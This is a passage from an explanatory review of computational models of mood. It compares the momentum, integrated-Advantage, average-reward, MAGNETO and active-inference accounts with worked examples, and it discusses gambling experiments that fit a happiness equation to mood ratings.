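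At a bias of 9, the lag and the mood are both 0.2. Mood then equals the true rate at which the reward is rising, and adding it to the expectation predicts the next reward exactly. In this sense, mood represents momentum. If mood averages perceived errors, as in the 2015 equations but with the bias added, a bias of 1 is enough to remove the lag. The perceived error and the mood both stay at 2, and the mood bonus of 2 accounts for the entire perceived error.

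Eldar and colleagues justify the running average with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy observations. If the average yield of each tree drifts at random, independently of the others, the ordinary value update is the best method and mood adds nothing. If the yield has a momentum that itself drifts, the best estimate requires a running average of prediction errors. When an unknown number of factors each affect some of the trees, an exact calculation may be impractical, and they propose mood as a simple approximation.

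A bias also has a drawback when rewards change once and then stay constant. If the reward jumps from 0 to 10, a rat without a bias takes 22 visits to raise its expectation above 9. With a bias of 1, again under the 2016 equations, it takes 12 visits, but the expectation then overshoots to 10.9 before settling. With a bias of 9, it takes five visits and overshoots to 16. How much bias is useful therefore depends on how often one improvement leads to another. Eldar and colleagues accept that people may infer momentum where there is none and become too optimistic or pessimistic. They take how common moods are as a sign that the benefits outweighed this harm during evolution, but this argument is weak because a common trait can also be a by-product of something else.

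Chelu (2025), in *Mood as an Extrapolation Engine for Adaptive Learning & Decision-Making*, found that a mood-like momentum term let simulated agents reach good behavior in fewer steps, particularly when rewards lay many actions away. The momentum acted directly on the agents' rule for choosing actions and left the perceived reward unchanged, so the result supports the general idea that extrapolating from recent changes can speed learning but does not test the bias that Eldar and colleagues propose.

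### How the feedback becomes unstable

Eldar and Niv simulated a learner that received a reward of 10 on each of 500 trials. Both learning rates were 0.1, and expectation and mood started at zero. At f = 1, expectation quickly reached 10 and mood became neutral. At f = 1.2, they report that both expectation and mood kept oscillating, although the reward never changed.

The cycle begins when good surprises in the first trials improve the learner's mood. A reward of 10 then seems larger than 10, and the expectation climbs past the true value. Once the expectation catches up with the inflated reward, the good surprises stop and mood fades. The reward seems like 10 again, which is disappointing because the learner now expects more. Mood turns bad, the reward seems smaller than it is, and the expectation sinks below 10. When mood recovers, the same reward is a pleasant surprise and the cycle starts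 again.

They also derived a general condition. Oscillations persist when f is above

e^[(1 + α/β)/r]

For a reward of 10 and equal learning rates, this is e^0.2, or about 1.22. The simulated value of 1.2 is very close to the boundary and may have been rounded down.

This threshold depends on r, so it depends on the units of reward. It is 1.22 for a reward of 10 dollars but 1.002 for the same reward counted as 1,000 cents. A learner with a bias of 1.1 would therefore have a stable mood if rewards were counted in dollars and an unstable one if they were counted in cents. The bias scales the reward proportionally, but mood still averages errors in raw units. An estimate of f is therefore weak evidence of whether a person's mood is stable unless the scale of the rewards is known.

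The additive form is easier to analyze. In the following worked example, the reward is constant, both learning rates are 0.1, and g is the gap between reward and expectation, r − v. If perceived errors feed mood, each trial changes the two quantities as follows:

g ← 0.9g − 0.1fm

m ← 0.1g + (0.9 + 0.1f)m

If objective errors feed mood, the first line is the same and the second becomes

m ← 0.1g + 0.9m

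When expectation and mood oscillate, they spiral around the point where g and m are both zero. On each trial, the spiral grows or shrinks by a factor equal to the square root of the determinant of the two equations' coefficient matrix. With perceived errors, the determinant is 0.81 + 0.1f, which reaches 1 when f is 1.9. With objective errors, it is 0.81 + 0.01f, which reaches 1 only when f is 19. The swings die out if f is below these values and grow if it is above them.

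The table shows what happens near the threshold when perceived errors feed mood.

| Mood bias (added) | Length of a cycle | Size of each swing relative to the same swing one cycle earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 69 trials | 4% |
| 1.5 | 63 trials | 27% |
| 1.8 | 63 trials | 73% |
| 1.9 | 63 trials | 100% |
| 2.0 | 63 trials | 137% |

After a surprise, a learner with a bias of 1.5 has a few noticeable mood swings before its mood settles. With a bias of 2, the swings keep growing. Above a bias of 4, the swings disappear, and mood keeps rising or keeps falling until something outside these equations stops it.

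When mood is near neutral, the multiplicative bias of 1.2 in Eldar and Niv's simulation corresponds to an additive bias of 10 × ln 1.2, or about 1.8. At that value, the swings would shrink by about a fifth with each cycle, slowly enough to look persistent over a few hundred trials.

Objective errors make the system much more stable because they remove the positive feedback. A good mood still raises expectations too fast, but higher expectations make the next objective error smaller, which brings mood back down. Any growing swings above 19 come from overcorrecting in discrete steps and would not occur if expectation and mood changed continuously.

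In their 2016 paper, Eldar and colleagues describe in words a loop in which a good mood makes outcomes seem better, which produces more good surprises and a still better mood. That loop depends on perceived errors, but their equation for mood uses objective ones. The 2015 equations fit the verbal account better. In those equations, the helpful and harmful levels of bias are also close together, since an added bias of 1 removes the lag behind a rising reward and an added bias of 1.9 makes mood unstable.

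Eldar and Niv found similar oscillations when they added a bias, left mood unlimited, included several sources of random reward, or used parameter values estimated from their participants. *The pursuit of happiness* raises a related concern about judging rewards by comparison. Its simulated agents learned faster when they compared rewards with prior expectations, but the values they learned could be far from the objective ones. This would cause problems if the standard of comparison later changed.

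### Predicted cycles of bipolar disorder

Eldar and Niv proposed their model as a possible explanation of bipolar disorder and cyclothymia, a milder condition with repeated highs and lows. The model predicts that people with a strong mood bias will swing between good and bad moods even when their circumstances stay the same, but only after something unexpected starts the swings. A simulated learner that begins with the correct expectation never has a prediction error, so its mood stays neutral however strong its bias.

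Chang and Chou worked out this prediction in more detail. They treated time as continuous and let mood fade at its own rate, k, instead of tying the fading to the learning rate for mood. In their model the neutral state becomes unstable when

fβ > α + k

The left side, called mood sensitivity, combines how strongly mood distorts rewards with how strongly surprises move mood. The right side combines how fast expectations adapt with how fast mood fades. If all the rates are equal, the threshold is a bias of 2, close to the 1.9 found trial by trial. A person could therefore become unstable without any increase in bias if their expectations adapt too slowly.

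Chang and Chou also added a term proportional to the cube of mood, which has little effect near neutral but pulls extreme moods back strongly. Beyond the threshold, mood settles into a repeating cycle of fixed size instead of swinging ever more widely. Below the threshold, higher sensitivity produces swings that take longer to die out. They interpret this as a continuous range from ordinary moodiness through cyclothymia to bipolar disorder. When they let circumstances change at random, the cycles became irregular but persisted.

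If good and bad surprises move mood by different amounts, the onset of the cycle depends, over much of the range, on roughly the average of the two sensitivities. Strong reactions to only one kind of surprise may therefore be enough to set it off. The highs outweigh the lows if those reactions are to good surprises, and the reverse is true if they are to bad ones.

Chang and Chou also simulated treatment, representing an antidepressant as a sudden lift in mood during a depressive episode. A small lift gave brief relief before the next manic episode came at about its usual time, while a large one made the mania start earlier. They represented lithium as a 20 percent cut in mood sensitivity, which gradually made the mood swings smaller. Doctors do see antidepressants trigger mania and lithium calm patients. But Chang and Chou knew both facts before they decided how to represent the drugs, so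 the agreement only mildly supports their model.

These models don't specify how long a cycle lasts in days or months. A trial in Eldar and Niv's slot-machine game took about 15 seconds, so a cycle of 63 trials would last about a quarter of an hour. Episodes of bipolar disorder usually last months. If a person has one emotionally important event a day, a six-month cycle would require learning rates of about 0.035. Such rates are not absurd, but rates measured during an hour of gambling may have little to do with those that operate over half a year.

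Mood may not cause the distortion. Eldar and Niv point out that a surprise could change a person's mood and, separately, bias how they perceive later rewards. The perceived rewards would then cycle in the same way, and mood would rise and fall with them. A treatment that lifted mood without changing the bias would not stop the cycle.

Eldar and Niv wrote that only studies following patients over time could establish whether this process underlies bipolar disorder. In *Misperceiving Momentum*, Moningka and Mason (2024) have since looked for the predicted bias in the brain responses of 21 people with the disorder, but brain scans during one task cannot show whether the bias produces mood cycles lasting months.

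### Predicted routes to depression

Eldar and colleagues propose that depression can result from learning too little from bad surprises. Someone who does not lower their expectations after a disappointment will be disappointed again by the next similar outcome.

Suppose a gamble pays 10 or 0 with equal probability, and a person's learning rate is 0.1 after a win but 0.05 after a loss. Their expectation settles around 6.7, where a win raises it by about as much as a loss lowers it (0.1 × 3.3 ≈ 0.05 × 6.7). The gamble pays 5 on average, so their overly optimistic expectation makes their average prediction error, and therefore their average mood, about −1.7.

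Reversing the two learning rates gives an expectation of 3.3 and an average mood of +1.7. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this may be the normal human condition, because most people report being fairly happy and most people avoid risk. As evidence for their account of depression, they cite the association of low serotonin with depression, risk-taking, and poor learning from bad outcomes.

They describe a second route, in which a bad mood is so intense or lasts so long that it reinforces itself. Outcomes seem worse than they are, and the resulting bad surprises lower mood further until expectations fall to match the perceived outcomes. This could happen more often with bad moods than good ones if bad moods distort perception more strongly. Testing that idea requires a model with separate biases for good and bad moods, such as the one in *A mechanistic account of serotonin’s impact on mood*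 (2020).

Chang and Chou offer a different explanation, in which mood itself reacts more strongly to bad surprises than to good ones. They simulated a person whose mood was eight times as sensitive to bad surprises as to good ones, and exposed them to a bad period followed by an equally long good one. The person's mood fell sharply and pushed their expectations below what the bad period justified. Their expectations had not fully recovered by the end of the good period.

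Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*, propose nearly the reverse of the 2016 account. Building on work by Daniel Bennett and Niv, they suggest that depressed people learn less than others from good surprises, and as much or more from bad ones. In the gambling example, this gives the low expectation of 3.3. They attribute the asymmetry to dopamine neurons, some of which respond more to good surprises than to bad ones. They suggest that chronic stress silences mainly this group, so the more pessimistic neurons dominate. They call this selective effect of stress the most speculative part of their theory.

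| Proposal | What is out of balance | Expectations | Why mood is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldar and colleagues | Expectations adjust too little to bad surprises | Too high | Outcomes keep disappointing |
| Chang and Chou | Mood reacts too strongly to bad surprises | Too low | Bad surprises outweigh good ones |
| Botvinick and colleagues | Expectations adjust too little to good surprises | Too low | Mood reflects the low expectations themselves |

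Botvinick and colleagues cite many studies in which depressed patients had trouble learning from rewards but less trouble, or none, learning from bad outcomes. They also cite evidence that depressed people tend to avoid risks. Both findings count against the idea that depressed people expect too much, but not against the momentum model as a whole, because Chang and Chou's version also produces low expectations.

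Eldar and colleagues disagree with Botvinick and colleagues because the two groups make different assumptions about what mood measures. If mood tracks prediction errors, a person who expects 3.3 from a gamble that pays 5 should be happier than someone who correctly expects 5, whereas if mood tracks expected reward, the first person should be sadder.

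## Advantage, average reward and expected precision as alternatives

The momentum model has trouble explaining two facts about mood. A small lottery prize is a good surprise, but the winner may feel worse on learning that the ticket they put back won the jackpot. People can also stay cheerful or miserable for years in circumstances that no longer surprise them. Several researchers have therefore replaced the prediction error with the value of an action compared with its alternatives, the overall level of reward, or the agent's confidence in its own predictions.

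### An action compared with its alternatives

In *A model of mood as integrated advantage*, Daniel Bennett, Guy Davidson and Yael Niv (2022) propose that mood is a running average of the Advantage of an agent's actions. The Advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the situation in which the agent took it:

A = Q − V

Q is the reward the agent can expect if it takes that action, including whatever the action leads to later. V is the reward it can expect from the situation before it acts. This is an average over the actions open to it, each weighted by how often the agent takes it. Mood then moves by a fraction β of the gap between the latest Advantage and itself:

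m ← m + β(A − m)

Suppose a rat at a fork expects eight drops of sugar water on the left and four on the right, and turns left three times out of four. The fork is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7 drops, so turning left has an Advantage of +1 and turning right an Advantage of −3. Over many visits the Advantages average zero, because the rat makes three left turns for every right turn. The same holds for any agent with accurate expectations, so a rich but familiar environment leaves mood neutral on average, as it does in the momentum model.

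The two models are closely related. If the amount on the left varies around eight drops and a rat turns left, its prediction errors relative to the value of the fork average +1, which is the Advantage of turning left. An agent that knows only what it received can therefore use each prediction error as a noisy estimate of the Advantage, and its mood will be the familiar running average of errors. The models differ when the agent also learns something about the actions it did not take.

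### Regret and habit

In a game with two boxes, each box has held five coins on average, and the player picks them equally often. Today the player opens the left box and finds seven coins, a prediction error of +2. The host then opens the right box, which held 15. If the player now values each box at what it contained, the choice was worth (7 + 15)/2 = 11 coins on average, and taking the left box had an Advantage of 7 − 11 = −4. The momentum model predicts a better mood, whereas Integrated Advantage predicts a worse one. The Advantage is still negative, at −0.8, if the player moves each value only a fifth of the way toward the new amount, to 5.4 coins for the left box and 7 for the right.

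If the right box had held one coin, the Advantage would have been +3, which is more than the prediction error. The player would have been relieved as well as pleased.

With two options, the formula reduces to the difference between their values multiplied by the probability that the agent would have taken the other one, so the Advantage depends on the agent's habits. In a scenario from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, two drivers each pick up a hitchhiker who robs them. One driver almost never gives lifts and the other often does, and most people expect the first to feel more regret. Suppose the robbery is worth −100, driving past is worth 0, and the drivers stop for 5 percent and 60 percent of hitchhikers, respectively. In hindsight, the first driver's decision had an Advantage of −95 and the second driver's had an Advantage of −40. If neither expected trouble, both had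 the same prediction error of −100.

Bennett and colleagues explain the difference between action and inaction in the same way. In a story by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, one investor switches to a worse stock, and another considers switching to a better one but keeps what he has. Each ends up $1,200 poorer than he could have been, yet most people think the one who switched feels worse. If investors switch only one time in ten, the Advantage is −$1,080 for switching and −$120 for keeping.

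If inaction hurts less only because it is more usual, the difference should reverse where people normally act. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002) found some evidence that it does. When a soccer team had already lost a match, people expected more regret from a coach who kept the same players and lost again than from one who changed the team and lost.

These scenarios are weaker evidence about mood than about regret. In them, people judge how an imagined character would feel after one event, and regret is an emotion rather than a mood because it is about that event. The model requires a run of regrets that turns into a lasting low mood, and no character in the scenarios has one.

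Luck is harder for integrated Advantage to explain when people have no choice. If only one action is possible, the agent is certain to take it, so the action's Advantage in hindsight is exactly zero. But the wheel-of-fortune draws in Eldar and Niv's experiment changed how people felt even though they had nothing to choose. Integrated Advantage can accommodate this if people treat the raw prediction error as their estimate of the Advantage. The model then needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when people use the raw error and when they reconsider the value of the whole situation, because without one it can fit almost any reaction to a win. An experiment could test such a rule by giving people identical winnings with and without a choice, and showing only some of them the outcome they missed.

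### Momentum in learning how to act

Bennett and colleagues base their account of mood's function on stochastic optimization, a family of methods for training neural networks on noisy data. These methods repeatedly estimate which way to adjust the network and take a small step in that direction. In a variant called momentum, the size of each step depends on a decaying sum of all the estimates so far. If the sum keeps 90 percent of its value from one step to the next, repeated estimates of +1 build up to a step of 10, while estimates that alternate between +1 and −1 produce steps of only about 0.5. Momentum therefore speeds up movement in directions that the data consistently support, and noise has little effect.

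An agent learns how to act by adjusting its policy, the probabilities with which it takes each action. After each action, it makes that action more likely if the Advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. Full momentum would require a separate decaying sum for every adjustable part of the policy, whereas mood is a single sum of the Advantages alone. Bennett and colleagues propose that an agent can use mood to approximate momentum, and so learn good actions faster when the environment is complex or noisy.

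A single number loses a lot of information, however. Unlike full momentum, mood doesn't record which actions went well, only that things went well. Suppose the agent adds its mood to the credit it gives its latest action, and that it currently turns left 80 percent of the time. Under the standard learning rule, a bonus of b strengthens the preference for left by 0.2b after a left turn and weakens it by 0.8b after a right turn. The average change is 0.8 × 0.2b − 0.2 × 0.8b = 0.

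So in this simple form, a mood bonus can't steer the agent toward better actions on average. On most occasions it makes the agent more likely to repeat its usual action when mood is good and less likely to when mood is bad. That could help an animal that has recently found a better way to forage, but it would also make a lucky animal persist with a poor one. In the momentum model, mood speeds up learning about fruit trees that all improve together. This benefit doesn't have the same problem, because the bonus there changes the expected reward itself.

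The two models also make different predictions about a season that improves every tree equally. The momentum model predicts a good mood. The Advantage model predicts no change in mood for an animal that could see all the trees, because no tree has become better relative to the others and the animal's average Advantage would be zero.

### Errors that add up to a level

Neither model explains why anyone would stay in a good mood when life is good but predictable. For that to happen, mood would have to reflect the level of reward. One kind of reinforcement learning shows that mood could still come from prediction errors in that case.

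Average-reward learners try to maximize the reward they get per unit of time over the long run. To do this, they keep an estimate of the average reward, r̄, alongside their estimates of what each situation is worth. Yi Wan, Abhishek Naik and Richard Sutton (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, describe a learner that updates both from the same prediction error:

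δ = r − r̄ + V(next) − V(now)

r̄ ← r̄ + ηδ

V(now) and V(next) are the values of the current and following situations, and η is a learning rate. Each error changes r̄ slightly and the change doesn't decay, so r̄ is η times the sum of all the learner's errors so far.

For a rat that always faces the same trough, the two values cancel and the error is r − r̄. The table uses the same rat as the momentum model. The rat initially expects nothing and finds ten drops at each of the first 50 visits, after which the supply falls to eight. All learning rates are 0.1.

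| Visit | Drops found | Average-reward estimate | Running average of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 10 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 8 | 8.7 | −0.7 |

Both columns come from the same errors. Old errors fade from the running average, so it returns to zero once the errors stop, while the sum keeps them and levels off at the reward itself. Whether mood represents change or level therefore depends on how fast the accumulated errors fade, and finding that a brain region or chemical signal accumulates prediction errors would not settle the question.

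The two values in the formula matter when rewards come at the end of a longer task. Suppose a monkey alternates between climbing a tree, which brings no reward, and eating ten fruits at the top. Its average reward is five fruits per step. If it compared each reward directly with the average, it would have an error of −5 on every climb and +5 at every meal, and with a learning rate of 0.1 its estimate would keep moving between 4.7 and 5.3. But being at the top is worth five fruits more than being at the bottom. Once the monkey has learned this, the gain in value during the climb offsets the missing reward, and both errors are zero. A mood based on this estimate would not fall every time the monkey did necessary but unrewarded work.

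Niv, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2007), in *Tonic dopamine*, used the average reward rate, r̄, to explain how vigorously animals act. Acting fast uses more energy, while acting slowly forgoes reward the animal could have earned in the meantime. If an action that takes τ seconds uses C/τ in energy and forgoes r̄τ in reward, the best τ is √(C/r̄). With C at 10 and an average of 0.1 drops a second, a rat should take 10 seconds. If the average rises to 0.4, it should take five. A higher average should speed up everything the rat does, including actions unrelated to food, because every action takes time.

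Niv and colleagues proposed that the slowly changing background level of dopamine signals the average reward, while brief bursts signal prediction errors. Their theory was about vigor rather than mood, but slow movement and speech are a common sign of depression, and the theory predicts that an animal will be slow for as long as its estimate of the average reward stays low. In the momentum model, mood recovers once expectations have fallen, so the model needs a separate explanation for lasting slowness.

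Any theory that ties mood to the level of reward has difficulty setting the neutral point, because ten drops a visit makes for a good mood only in comparison with some standard. If the standard is what the species evolved to need, a rat that steadily gets ten drops stays cheerful for life. If the standard is what this rat has usually had, it eventually rises to ten drops, and the average-reward theory becomes a prediction-error theory in which the expectation changes very slowly. Evidence that mood fully adapts to a lasting improvement would count against the first version but not the second. To refute the second, researchers would have to show that mood adapts as quickly as expectations do.

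The two theories are easier to separate over an hour in the laboratory. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, write many of the published models as versions of one equation. Leaving aside a drift over time, it is

mood = baseline + a × (decaying sum of outcomes) + b × (decaying sum of expected values)

If mood depends on prediction errors, b should equal −a, so that a fully expected win has no effect, whereas b should be zero if mood depends on the level of reward. Carrillo and colleagues generated artificial ratings from different versions of the equation, fitted every version to them, and checked whether the fitting identified the version that had generated them. With 75 ratings, it almost always distinguished versions with an effect of expected value from versions without one, provided that good and bad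 outcomes had equal weight. At the level of noise they estimated in real ratings, the correlations between true and fitted weights were still above 0.67. Fitting the equation to mood ratings can therefore distinguish the two accounts, at least for players who know the odds they face.

Both theories also assume that recent events matter most, except during the long period an average-reward learner may need to reach its level. *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* reports evidence, however, that early events in a session can influence mood more than later ones. A model produces this pattern if mood is the sum of expectations and each expectation is the average of all previous outcomes. The first outcome makes up all of the second trial's expectation, half of the third's and a third of the fourth's, so by the fourth trial its total weight is 1.83, compared with 0.33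 for the third outcome. Because expectations raise mood in this model, it is closer to the theories of level than to the momentum model.

### Counting the cost

Animals pay for rewards with time, effort and danger, and none of the formulas so far has a separate place for these. Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues (2023) include them in *Origins and consequences of mood flexibility*, which presents a model they call MAGNETO. As Carrillo and colleagues describe it, each outcome moves mood toward the reward minus the cost:

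m ← m + α(reward − cost − m)

In MAGNETO, a rat that gets ten drops a visit, at an effort worth four drops, ends up with a mood of 6. If the lever becomes stiffer, so that the effort is worth nine drops, mood falls to 1 and stays low for as long as the work is hard, although the rat gets as much to drink as before. A model that averages only errors about the drops would predict no change. One that also counted effort as a negative reward would predict a dip, followed by recovery once the rat was used to the stiffer lever.

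Mood then affects choice directly by adding a bonus to the value of options that offer a larger reward but have some drawback. In a bad mood, the bonus is negative. Suppose a person can have €12 now, or €30 for a tiring job they would pay €20 to avoid. The job is worth €10 to them, so they take the €12. If a good mood adds €3, the job is worth €13 and they accept it. In an equally bad mood, it is worth €7. The size of the bonus doesn't depend on the size of the drawback, so it matters most when the options are nearly equal in value.

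In *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions*, Heerema, Carrillo and colleagues (2023) explain why they prefer a bonus for costly actions to the mechanism of Eldar and colleagues, which corrects the value of a tree only after the animal has visited it. With the bonus, an animal whose mood improves after finding the first fruits of spring goes looking for other fruits, and for small prey leaving their burrows, before it has any new experience of them. Heerema and colleagues expect the bonus to operate automatically, even when someone's good mood has nothing to do with the choice they face.

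They later detected such a bonus in people's choices, but they changed mood with feedback on a quiz and did not vary the effort it required. Their result supports the claim that mood affects choice, but it does not test the rule for how mood changes. A direct test would keep rewards constant while making them gradually harder to earn.

A summary on the website of ENS-PSL, a university in Paris, defines mood in MAGNETO slightly differently, as the average value of all possible actions rather than the average outcome. For an animal that always takes the best of three actions with net values of 6, 2 and −2, the average action value is 2 but the average outcome is 6. The two definitions also lead to different predictions for the two boxes. If mood is the average outcome, the seven coins raise it and the unopened box has no effect. If mood is the average value of all actions, finding 15 coins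 in the other box should raise it, because the game now looks more rewarding, whereas Integrated Advantage predicts that seeing the missed prize lowers mood.

The model also does not specify how an animal in a bad mood recovers. A strongly negative bonus stops it from foraging, so it may never find out that conditions have improved. If resting counts as an action with no reward or penalty, each period of rest moves mood back toward zero and the animal eventually tries again. If only foraging changes mood, the animal's mood stays low and it does not resume foraging. The second version looks more like severe depression, in which people withdraw from activities that might help them. But most low moods lift without outside intervention, which suggests that something like the first version applies to most people.

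### Falling uncertainty and expected precision

Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has no separate quantity for reward. In this theory, the brain has a model of the world that predicts what it will sense. Free energy is an upper limit on how surprising its sensations are under that model. The brain can lower free energy by changing the model, which is perception and learning, or by acting so that its sensations match the predictions. The theory treats preferences as predictions. A well-adapted animal predicts that it will be fed and warm, so hunger and cold count as surprising and it acts to end them.

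Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional valence and the free-energy principle*, define valence as the rate at which free energy falls, so a state is positive while free energy is falling and negative while it is rising. In a simple case, free energy equals surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability of the animal's sensations under its model. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4, surprise falls from 2.3 to 1.6 to 0.9, and valence is about +0.7 at each step. If the probability then stays at 0.4, valence is zero, as it would be if the probability were steady at 0.9. As in the momentum model, feeling depends on the direction of change, not on how good things already are.

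In their theory, valence also sets how fast the animal learns. When sensations increasingly violate the animal's predictions, valence is negative and learning speeds up, because the animal's model is probably out of date. When sensations increasingly fit the predictions, valence is positive and learning slows down. In the momentum model, by contrast, good and bad moods can both speed up learning when rewards are moving in the same direction as mood.

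An unexpected gift is hard to explain under this definition. The gift is surprising, so free energy should rise and the recipient should feel worse. One could reply that people always predict good things for themselves at some deeper level, but then the theory needs an independent way to identify those predictions.

In *Deeply felt affect*, Casper Hesp, Ryan Smith and colleagues (2021) give a better answer by tying valence to the agent's confidence in its own model of action, which they call subjective fitness. The technical term for this confidence is precision. Suppose an agent scores going left at 2 and going right at 1. It goes left 95 percent of the time with a precision of 3, 73 percent with a precision of 1, and 57 percent, close to chance, with a precision of 0.3. Evidence that favors what the agent was already inclined to do raises its precision and produces positive valence, and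 evidence against it does the reverse. On this account, an unexpected gift can feel good if it suggests that the recipient has been doing the right things.

Hesp and colleagues simulated an agent that learned how a T-shaped maze worked and then faced a reversal of what it had learned. An agent that kept track of its own valence could adjust its confidence before each new choice. The simulation shows that the mechanism works in one small environment designed for it, but not that animals or people have it.

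In *What Is Mood?*, James Clark, Stuart Watson and Friston (2018) apply the idea to longer periods. According to *How mood tunes prediction*, they propose that emotions track how uncertain the consequences of action are, and that moods are expectations about that uncertainty. In their account, people with major depression are certain of meeting an unpredictable, volatile world, while people with anxiety disorders expect such a world with little confidence. People with mania are highly confident of good outcomes. The account therefore has at least two quantities, what a person expects and how sure they are of it, so it can distinguish depression from anxiety, which a single running average can't. Eldar and colleagues left open whether an anxious mood could be momentum in bad outcomes.

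*How mood tunes prediction* itself stays closer to the momentum model. It describes mood as the overall momentum in the reduction of free energy, and treats rewards as sensations the person expects. In that form, the theory mostly restates the momentum model, and it would be hard to find an experiment that supported only one of them.

Expected precision makes a more distinctive prediction. If one rat gets five drops at every visit and another gets ten or none at random, both get the same average reward, and the second rat's prediction errors average zero. If the rats value every drop equally, the momentum and average-reward models predict the same average mood for both, although the second rat's mood will fluctuate more. If mood is an expectation about uncertainty, the second rat should be in a worse mood. The rats in Harding and colleagues' experiment fit this prediction, since their housing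 was distinguished by random disturbances. But the disturbances were also unpleasant, so the experiment can't separate the effects of unpredictability and hardship. A fair test would compare these rats with others given the same damp bedding and tilted cages on a fixed schedule. Expected precision also has trouble explaining why people play slot machines for pleasure, since the uncertainty should lower their mood, unless they enjoy the moment it is resolved.

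### What each model predicts

The table compares the models on four cases. The first three assume that costs are stable and that the pattern has lasted long enough for the subject to get used to it. "High" reward means high by a standard that does not change with recent experience. The last column shows the two-box game, in which the player expected five coins, found seven and then saw 15 in the other box.

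| Model of mood | Constant high reward | Steadily rising reward | Steadily falling reward | A better option missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation of reward | Good | Improving | Worsening, but still good while reward is high | Better, because both boxes suggest a rich world |
| Momentum | Neutral | Good | Bad, even while reward is high | Better, because seven is more than five |
| Integrated Advantage | Neutral | Good if the subject sees only its own reward; neutral if it sees all options rise equally | Bad if the subject sees only its own reward; neutral if it sees all options fall equally | Worse |
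| Average reward | Good | Improving | Worsening, but still good while reward is high | Slightly better, whatever the other box held |
| MAGNETO | Good if reward exceeds cost | Improving | Worsening, and bad once cost exceeds reward | Better, and more so if mood averages over all possible actions |
| Rate of fall in free energy | Neutral | Good if the rise brings the subject closer to what it is adapted to expect | Bad if the fall takes it further away | Depends on how surprising the second box is |
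| Expected precision | Good if the reward is reliable | Good if the rise confirms that the subject's actions work | Bad if the fall makes its actions seem unreliable | Worse if it makes the player doubt how they choose |

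## Experiments on what moves people's mood ratings

Gambling games let an experimenter control what people expect as well as what they get, because the screen shows the possible prizes and the odds are simple. *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014) introduced a game that many later studies adapted.

In each of 150 rounds, players chose between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Some rounds offered only gains and some only losses. In the rest, the gamble could bring a gain or a loss, and the guaranteed amount was £0. Players who gambled waited six seconds for the result. After every two or three rounds, players answered the question "How happy are you at this moment?" by moving a cursor along a line from "very unhappy" to "very happy".

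Twenty-six people played the game in a brain scanner. They started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average. Their successive happiness ratings typically differed by 17 points on a 100-point scale, although no prize was larger than £3. Despite the players' winnings, their average rating went from 60 at the start to 54 at the end, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### The happiness equation

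Rutledge and colleagues explained each rating as a baseline plus three sums of earlier events:

happiness = w₀ + w_CR × ΣCR + w_EV × ΣEV + w_RPE × ΣRPE

If the player chose a guaranteed amount in a round, that amount is the round's CR. If the player gambled instead, the round has an EV, the gamble's expected value, and an RPE, the prediction error from its outcome. In each sum, an event from k rounds ago is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. The weights w set how strongly each kind of event affects happiness, and w₀ is the player's baseline happiness.

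The equation, fitted to each player separately, explained an average of 47 percent of the variation in ratings. All three weights were positive, and prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values. The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so £1 won five rounds ago had 8 percent of the effect of £1 just won. Rutledge and colleagues concluded that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected rather than how well they are going.

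To check whether players were instead reporting how much money they thought they had, the researchers ran the game with 22 people who could always see their running total. The weights followed the same pattern. People who earned more became somewhat happier in this version, but the equation's predictions from the last ten rounds explained the link between earnings and happiness.

In a phone version, 18,420 unpaid players each made 30 choices for points and rated their happiness 12 times. Rutledge and colleagues divided them into 92 groups of about 200. All three weights were positive in every group, and the error weight was larger than the expectation weight in 91. The pattern held even in each player's first rating after a choice, when players had had little time to guess what the researchers were looking for.

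The phone data matter because the laboratory samples overlapped. Twenty-one people from the scanner experiment returned for one follow-up experiment and 11 for another. In an independent test in Belgium, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) registered their plan in advance and ran the game with 50 people and prizes half as large. The equation explained 54 percent of the variation in ratings, and the weights again had the expected signs and order.

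The forgetting factor was higher than in the original study, at 0.81, so a win five rounds ago kept 35 percent of its effect. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues suggest that the factor was higher because their players could see their total earnings between ratings. They also compared nine versions of the equation and, unlike Rutledge and colleagues, found that none was clearly best. The original version was the best for only 26 percent of people. For another 20 percent, the best version included only the amounts they received, not their expectations.

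### When expectations lower happiness

A positive weight on prediction errors does not show by itself that expectations lower happiness. The error is the reward R minus the expected value, so each gamble's expected value enters the equation twice, once with each sign. Collecting the terms gives

w_EV·EV + w_RPE·(R − EV) = w_RPE·R + (w_EV − w_RPE)·EV

If the weights on expected value and prediction error are equal, the expected value cancels out and only the reward affects happiness. If the expected-value weight, w_EV, is zero, happiness depends only on the prediction error. High expectations lower happiness only if the prediction-error weight is larger than w_EV, so the crucial result is how the two weights compare.

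In the replication, happiness rose by 6 points for each euro of expected value and by 15 points for each euro of prediction error. The table applies these weights to a gamble between winning €1 and winning nothing, and to one between losing €1 and losing nothing.

| Outcome | Expected value | Prediction error | Effect of expectation | Effect of error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins €1 instead of €0 | +€0.50 | +€0.50 | +3.0 | +7.5 | +10.5 |
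| Gets €0 instead of €1 | +€0.50 | −€0.50 | +3.0 | −7.5 | −4.5 |
| Gets €0 instead of losing €1 | −€0.50 | +€0.50 | −3.0 | +7.5 | +4.5 |

Getting nothing lowers happiness when the player could have won and raises it when the player could have lost. If both weights were 15, getting nothing would have no effect in either case.

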